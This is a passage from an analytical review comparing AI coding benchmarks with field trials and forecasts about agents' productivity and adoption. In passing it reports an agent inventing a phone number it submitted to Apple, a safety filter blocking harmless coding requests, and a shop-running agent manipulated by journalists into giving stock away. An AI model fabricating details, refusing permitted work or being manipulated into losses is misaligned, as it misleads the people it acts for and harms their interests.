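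A third explanation, which Hua also considers likely, is that SWE-Bench Pro misses what matters in real work. It doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a vague request means or revise its code after a review, and its tests have many flaws. This may well be true, but the flat merge rate is poor evidence for it, because even a perfect measure of programming ability would fail to predict the merge rate if developers gave agents only easy tasks.

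The 10.8-point gap may also overstate the practical difference between the two models. Fable 5 led by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by only 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, its score was just 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article. The Terminal-Bench lead was small largely because Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request in about one run in five, and Opus 4.8 took over.

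The same substitution could happen in a developer's own work. When Anthropic restored access in July, it added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay extra for it. These limits help explain why, after Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the pull requests that credited Claude named that model. They also make that period a weak test of the model.

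Researchers could distinguish between the three interpretations by randomly assigning developers a stronger or weaker model for tasks the weaker one often fails, recording how long the developers take, and having someone else review the code.

### Experiments that fix the tasks

Some earlier experiments did part of this. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly assigned each to use one of 13 language models or no AI. They worked on tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experts graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the pay.

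In Merali's study, people who had a model released a year later finished about 8% faster. This is compatible with Hua's result, although Hua lists it as a finding that differs. The upgrades in Hua's study mostly came about two months apart, and at 8% a year, two months of progress would reduce working time by only about 1.4%. If developers spent all of that time on more pull requests, their weekly count would rise by about 1.4%. That is well inside Hua's interval of −4.9% to +10.2%, so Hua's study could not have detected improvement at that rate.

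The 8% figure is also uncertain. It is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and Merali assigned the people without AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. Unless the calculation separates them from those with AI, part of the 8% comes from having any AI at all rather than from progress between models.

The estimate also comes from people using a chatbot with limited access to tools, rather than an agent. This was true even on what Merali calls agentic tasks, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The time participants took on those tasks fell by 4.8% a year, which could be chance, compared with 10.7% on analysis and writing tasks. The smaller drop may be due more to the chatbot's limited tools than to slow progress in agents.

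Merali's most surprising finding is that people did no better on the analysis and writing tasks when they had a stronger model. When the models did these tasks alone, the weakest got grades of about 3.3 and the strongest more than 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever one they had. They improved on the weak models' drafts, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model produced alone. They had no financial reason to aim for a 7 rather than a 5, but an average of 4.3 means that many missed the bonus. A stronger model doesn't improve the finished work if its user rewrites or ignores the good parts.

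Better models did improve quality in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators (Merali, 2024). For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The limit in the later experiment may therefore depend on the work or the people, rather than being a general rule about how people use AI.

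Both of Merali's experiments relate productivity to a model's age or training, not to its benchmark scores. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, directly tested whether models with higher scores make programmers more productive. They gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. They randomly assigned each person either no model or one of seven whose scores on standard coding benchmarks varied widely. Programmers with higher-scoring models generally got more done, particularly by finishing tasks faster, but a large gap in scores didn't always come with a similarly large gap in productivity.

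Mozannar and colleagues chose tasks that none of the models could solve perfectly, so a better model had room to help. Their result fits the explanation that Hua's developers were giving agents tasks that were too easy. They also found that the rate at which programmers accepted a model's suggestions correlated with how helpful they thought it was, but not with their performance. This is a reason for caution about Hua's main outcome, because an author who merges their own pull request is also accepting a model's suggestion. Mozannar's study tested autocomplete and chatbots from 2024 on small exercises, though, so it can't show how much an extra ten points on SWE-Bench Pro helps today.

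The effect of a real model upgrade is hard to separate from other changes. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Hua, 2024) compares open-source packages written in Python with packages in R, another programming language. It reports that contributions to the Python packages rose after GitHub Copilot received a better model in June 2022. Because the study compared projects rather than people, some of the increase could have come from new contributors rather than more work by existing ones.

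### Explaining the conflict of 2025

The best-known gap between benchmarks and field results dates from early 2025. According to METR, the best models could then complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet the experienced developers in its trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists the gap between benchmarks and field results among the central findings on productivity.

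The two numbers measure different things, though:

| | SWE-bench Verified | METR's 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly fixes that take under an hour | Real tasks that took two hours on average |
| Standard of success | The patch passes the tests | The developer is satisfied and the change gets through review |
| Human role | None | An expert on the project chooses when to use AI and checks the result |
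| Result | Share of tasks solved | Time per task |

To see which of these differences mattered, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The same model succeeded about half the time on METR's usual tasks that took people an hour.

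The similarity of those two success rates suggests that the trial's tasks weren't unusually difficult for AI, at least in the main logic of the code. But the human solutions to the 18 tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified patches that METR later showed to maintainers. A developer needs much longer to check 500 lines than 17, even if the agent got the logic right.

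The standard of success made a bigger difference. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts, and none was ready to merge. Each had at least three of five kinds of problems, such as missing documentation or bad formatting. The four attempts that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original task took. The sample is tiny, 15 of the 18 tasks came from one project, and the reviewers weren't its maintainers. But the later study with maintainers also found that many patches that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge.

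Low quality alone doesn't explain why the developers got slower. METR estimated that making the agent's code mergeable would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 attempts, including those that failed the tests. Writing the code by hand had taken about 78 minutes. A developer who started from the agent's draft should therefore have finished sooner, unless instructing the agent, waiting for it and finding the faults took more than 36 minutes. Finding faults was easier for METR's reviewers than for the trial's developers, because only the reviewers had a finished human solution to compare with each draft.

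The rest of the explanation has to come from how people and AI worked together. The developers knew their projects very well and overestimated how much AI was helping them. They may also have got less out of the models than a benchmark does. Becker and colleagues note that the developers had the models generate relatively little text, whereas an agent on a benchmark can work through a task in many steps. The researchers couldn't tell how much this mattered, because earlier experiments had found speedups even with light use of the models.

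Both numbers are probably wrong to some extent. SWE-bench Verified contains faulty tests and tasks that models may have memorised, and the trial's slowdown could have been as small as 2%. But the numbers would be compatible even if both were right. If an agent passes the tests on half of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of those patches, it produces acceptable work a quarter of the time. On one-hour tasks, a developer who discards the bad patches and does the work by hand then saves time only if checking each patch takes less than 15 minutes. If each check takes 20 minutes, the average task takes 65 minutes instead of 60, even though the agent's benchmark score of 50% is accurate.

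## Which evidence should settle which claim?

Most people who follow agents closely trust one kind of evidence above the rest, usually the kind that answers the question they care about.

### What people count as decisive

Comparing agents over time requires tasks that stay the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every new model, in which the model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Shared tasks also let different researchers compare their methods. The statistician David Donoho, whom Kapoor and colleagues cite, calls this the "secret sauce" behind 50 years of success in machine learning.

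Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their coauthors would give up that comparability for early warning. They argue that AI spreads through society more slowly than its abilities improve, so institutions have time to prepare if they learn early what agents can do at their best.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure whether people become better able to reach their goals, whether that lasts, and who benefits, rather than the quality of an agent's output. In their example of a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, they would measure the effects separately for senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the finished software. An average would hide these differences, since a tool could save senior engineers time while junior ones stop learning.

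They support their case with 28 AI deployments. In one, a system that warns hospitals about sepsis missed 67% of cases, although it had done well in internal tests. Lobentanzer reports that the developer put its accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an outside health system measured 0.63. This case strongly supports independent testing. It gives weaker support for measuring human outcomes, because a better accuracy test would have exposed the problem without tracking what happened to patients.

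Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company sold thousands of robots to factories, puts the most weight on deployment at scale. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that reaching mass use is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He thinks software typically needs 20 years or more. Linux, for example, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks comes close to saying that sustained paid use is the only evidence that counts. Still, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) sees "real progress" in coding assistants, though in a narrow field.

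In *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport is also impatient with forecasts and wants people to respond to what AI can do now. He objects to a newspaper article that cited a claim that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of a call centre's staff. That might mean that agents could answer 80% of the calls on a good day, or that the centre could run with a fifth of its staff.

### Where they really disagree

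Many of these positions are compatible. Kapoor can show that an agent is able to publish an app, and Brooks may still be right to doubt that firms will depend on such agents any time soon. Mondal and Bhardwaj ask a different question, because even a widely used agent could leave some of its users worse off.

People disagree about whether success on tasks that a program can grade will carry over to work that needs judgement. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, but Anthropic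 deliberately chose moments when the human choice was poor, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects rather than single steps. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for models and computing, and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after weak tests, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The test covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Still, this is better evidence about whether agents could complete open-ended research in mid-2026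 than a comparison of single steps. It can't show how soon that will change, which is the main point in dispute.

The other real disagreement is about how quickly people will adopt AI once it can do the work. Brooks expects adoption to take decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he expects the spread of AI to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He points to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Revenue is evidence of paid use, which a sceptic like Brooks should respect, and growth of that size makes it doubtful that adoption will take 20 years. But it doesn't show that customers need fewer employees, so Brooks could still be right about how long AI will take to reshape the economy, even if he is wrong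 about adoption.

### Matching evidence to claims

Kirgis and colleagues describe how people reason from a score to an ability, then to usefulness, and then to safe deployment. Each step needs its own evidence. The table shows what evidence each of the four kinds of claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence that can confirm it | Evidence that can refute it | Common evidence that does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
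| Possibility: an agent can do this at least once | One genuine success, with logs and a full account of human help | Nothing conclusively; repeated failure by skilled people using several scaffolds makes it unlikely | One failed run, a low score in one scaffold, slow adoption |
| Reliability: it succeeds this often | Repeated runs on a fair sample of the work, judged by the standard its users apply | The same kind of runs, if the success rate is clearly lower than claimed | A demo, a score on easier or different tasks, the number of users |
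| Usefulness: people get more or better work done with it | A randomized trial or another sound comparison with work done without it; for the claim that it is useful for something, renewals by people who pay for it and are free to stop | The same kind of comparison, if it rules out a worthwhile gain | A benchmark score, the share of code AI writes, users' estimates of time saved |
| Replacement: it takes over a job or a share of one | Months of work of the same quality and amount with fewer people, including those who help the agent | For a whole job, one essential part that still needs a person; for a share, no fall in the human work needed | Falling headcount alone, the share of chats AI handles, a trial of time per task |

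A trial refutes a usefulness claim only if it measures the promised benefit. Microsoft advertised that its note-taking tool for doctors saved five minutes per patient visit. Lobentanzer describes a randomized trial with 238 doctors in which the tool had no clear effect on time spent writing notes. That is a reason to doubt the advertisement, but the promised saving may have included time spent on other work. Because doctors in the trial used the AI tools in only about a third of visits, the trial is also stronger evidence about what a hospital gains by offering such a tool than about how much the tool helps a doctor who uses it.

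### "An agent can't publish an app unaided"

Kapoor and colleagues nearly made this claim on 16 April 2026, when they wrote that "the agent couldn't completely automate the task" of publishing an iPhone app, but added that it came extremely close. Their evidence was one run in which people stepped in five times, once because the agent had lost track of some login details.

The run proves what they wrote about one agent on one occasion, but it doesn't prove that agents in general can't do the task. The general claim is literally true, but only because Apple requires a person to set up the developer account and the team had to approve the release, so even a perfect agent would need that help.

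The claim is probably false by now as a claim about ability, at least for simple apps. The agent asked for help but then found a way to continue by itself, so a similar run without that request would need only the help that Apple's rules require. One such run would settle the matter, though a strict judge would also want the agent to ask for a real phone number, because this agent invented the one it gave Apple.

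### "AI makes experienced developers slower"

*Study on AI Coding Tools* (Tsai, 2025) quotes METR's July 2025 summary of its trial: "AI makes them slower". "Them" referred to the developers in the trial, and in the next sentence METR called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". Without that sentence, the present tense makes the quotation sound like a general fact about AI.

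A randomized trial is the right kind of evidence for this claim, but the trial by Becker and colleagues supports it only for the 16 participants and the tools they had in early 2025.

As a statement about late 2026, the claim has no good support and is probably false. AI probably now makes experienced developers faster, but METR's second trial doesn't prove it, because its results were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

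### "AI is writing 90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by 10 September at the latest, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as "90% of all the code produced" and said the change could kill thousands of jobs.

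Amodei hadn't said whose code his 90% forecast covered. If he meant all code, the forecast was wrong. Only about 0.5% of commits to widely used packages in August 2025 carried an agent's mark. Such counts miss a lot of agents' work, but not enough for the true share to have been 90%.

The more generous reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published at about the same time by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the company-wide share of merged code nearer 50%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away would bring it closer to 90%. The estimate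 is rough because it relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, but Amodei's answer to Benioff also suggests that the average was below 90%.

Later evidence shows that the forecast was too early but not absurd. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. One engineer's report proves that it is possible to work that way, but it is weak evidence about a whole company. By May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. The Decoder reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count. Measured by merged code, then, Anthropic missed the September deadline and probably still hadn't reached 90% eight months later.

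The share of code written by AI was the right evidence for a forecast about that share, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI does 90% of that work without the engineer spending any time on instructions or checking. This frees 27% of the week, which lets the engineer do about 1.37 times as much work. Redwood Research guesses that productivity less than doubles when AI writes 90% of the code.

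Amodei largely agrees. In early 2026 he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but that 90% of lines was a very weak criterion and people had mistaken it for a prediction about 90% of engineers. He described successive milestones: AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. He expects the last milestone too, but evidence for the first doesn't confirm that prediction.

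### How much human help may a success include?

For a possibility claim, help is acceptable if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested and the report mentions it. It can be hard to say which obstacles are unrelated. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the lost login details to poor memory management and say the agent had the underlying ability to log in. But if the question is whether agents can handle a ten-day job, keeping track of things is arguably a large part of the ability being tested.

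Help given before a run starts is easier to overlook. Anthropic had agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether an idea had worked. The agents whose papers reviewers rejected had only a research question. The projects differed in other ways too, but a measurable goal may be the most valuable help a person can give an agent.

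Reliability claims need a stricter rule, under which a run that needed help counts as a failure if the intended user won't be there to help. Claims that an agent is useful should count the helper's time against the agent's benefit, and claims that it can replace workers should count the helpers as staff.

Companies don't always disclose when people are helping their systems. Brooks scores his own technology predictions every year, and he has a category for achievements that seem to involve no human intervention but depend on people the company doesn't mention. His main examples are self-driving taxis, and he expects that how often people have to intervene will decide whether the taxis make money.

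A company also can't tell from an average rate alone how many helpers it needs. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The same could happen with office agents. If 1,000 agents each need two minutes of help a day, two people on duty can handle the requests as long as they are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a supplier changes its website and all the agents get stuck within the same hour, the company needs 34 people to handle the requests in that hour.

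### When does a negative result expire?

When an agent fails a well-run test, the result remains true of that agent but goes out of date as evidence about current agents. In May 2025, Claude fell short of a skilled person on Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program. Less than a year later, a newer model beat the human mark by a factor of 13.

METR's time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how fast this happens for tasks like those METR uses. With the same illustrative slope as before (β = 0.7), an agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs its horizon to double a little more than three times to reach 50%. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 11 months, and reaching 80% takes about 18 months in all. A finding that agents usually fail at such a task may therefore be out of date within a year, while a finding that they aren't reliable enough to work alone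 can stay true for longer.

These figures don't apply to all work. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects aren't harder for agents, and a single release in November 2026 nearly doubled the best score. Progress could also be much slower on work that nobody can grade automatically.

The cause of a failure is often a better guide than its age to whether newer agents will repeat it. A newer model may well keep track of its login details, but it won't change Apple's rules. Some failures have several causes, and newer models may fix only some of them. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, an agent ran a small shop and lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. Kapoor and colleagues report that a later version advertised a profit every week, but journalists from the Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving everything away. People could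 still manipulate the agent, even though the finding that it couldn't run the shop at a profit was out of date.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues put "yet" in the title of their study of AI research and plan to repeat such tests with new models. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on one product. The researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and they recruited coauthors with other views. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, so readers can see who expected the agents to fail. This makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

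Until someone repeats a test, people can dismiss any failure by saying that the next model will fix it, just as they can say that an untried prompt would have worked. Someone who says the next model will fix it is making a forecast, and should give a date and say what would count as success. Sceptics can do the same, as Brooks has since 2018 by attaching "no earlier than" dates to many of his predictions. If a sceptic wrote that no agent would get an open-ended research paper past expert reviewers before 2028, one accepted paper could refute the claim, and readers would know when to stop relying on it.
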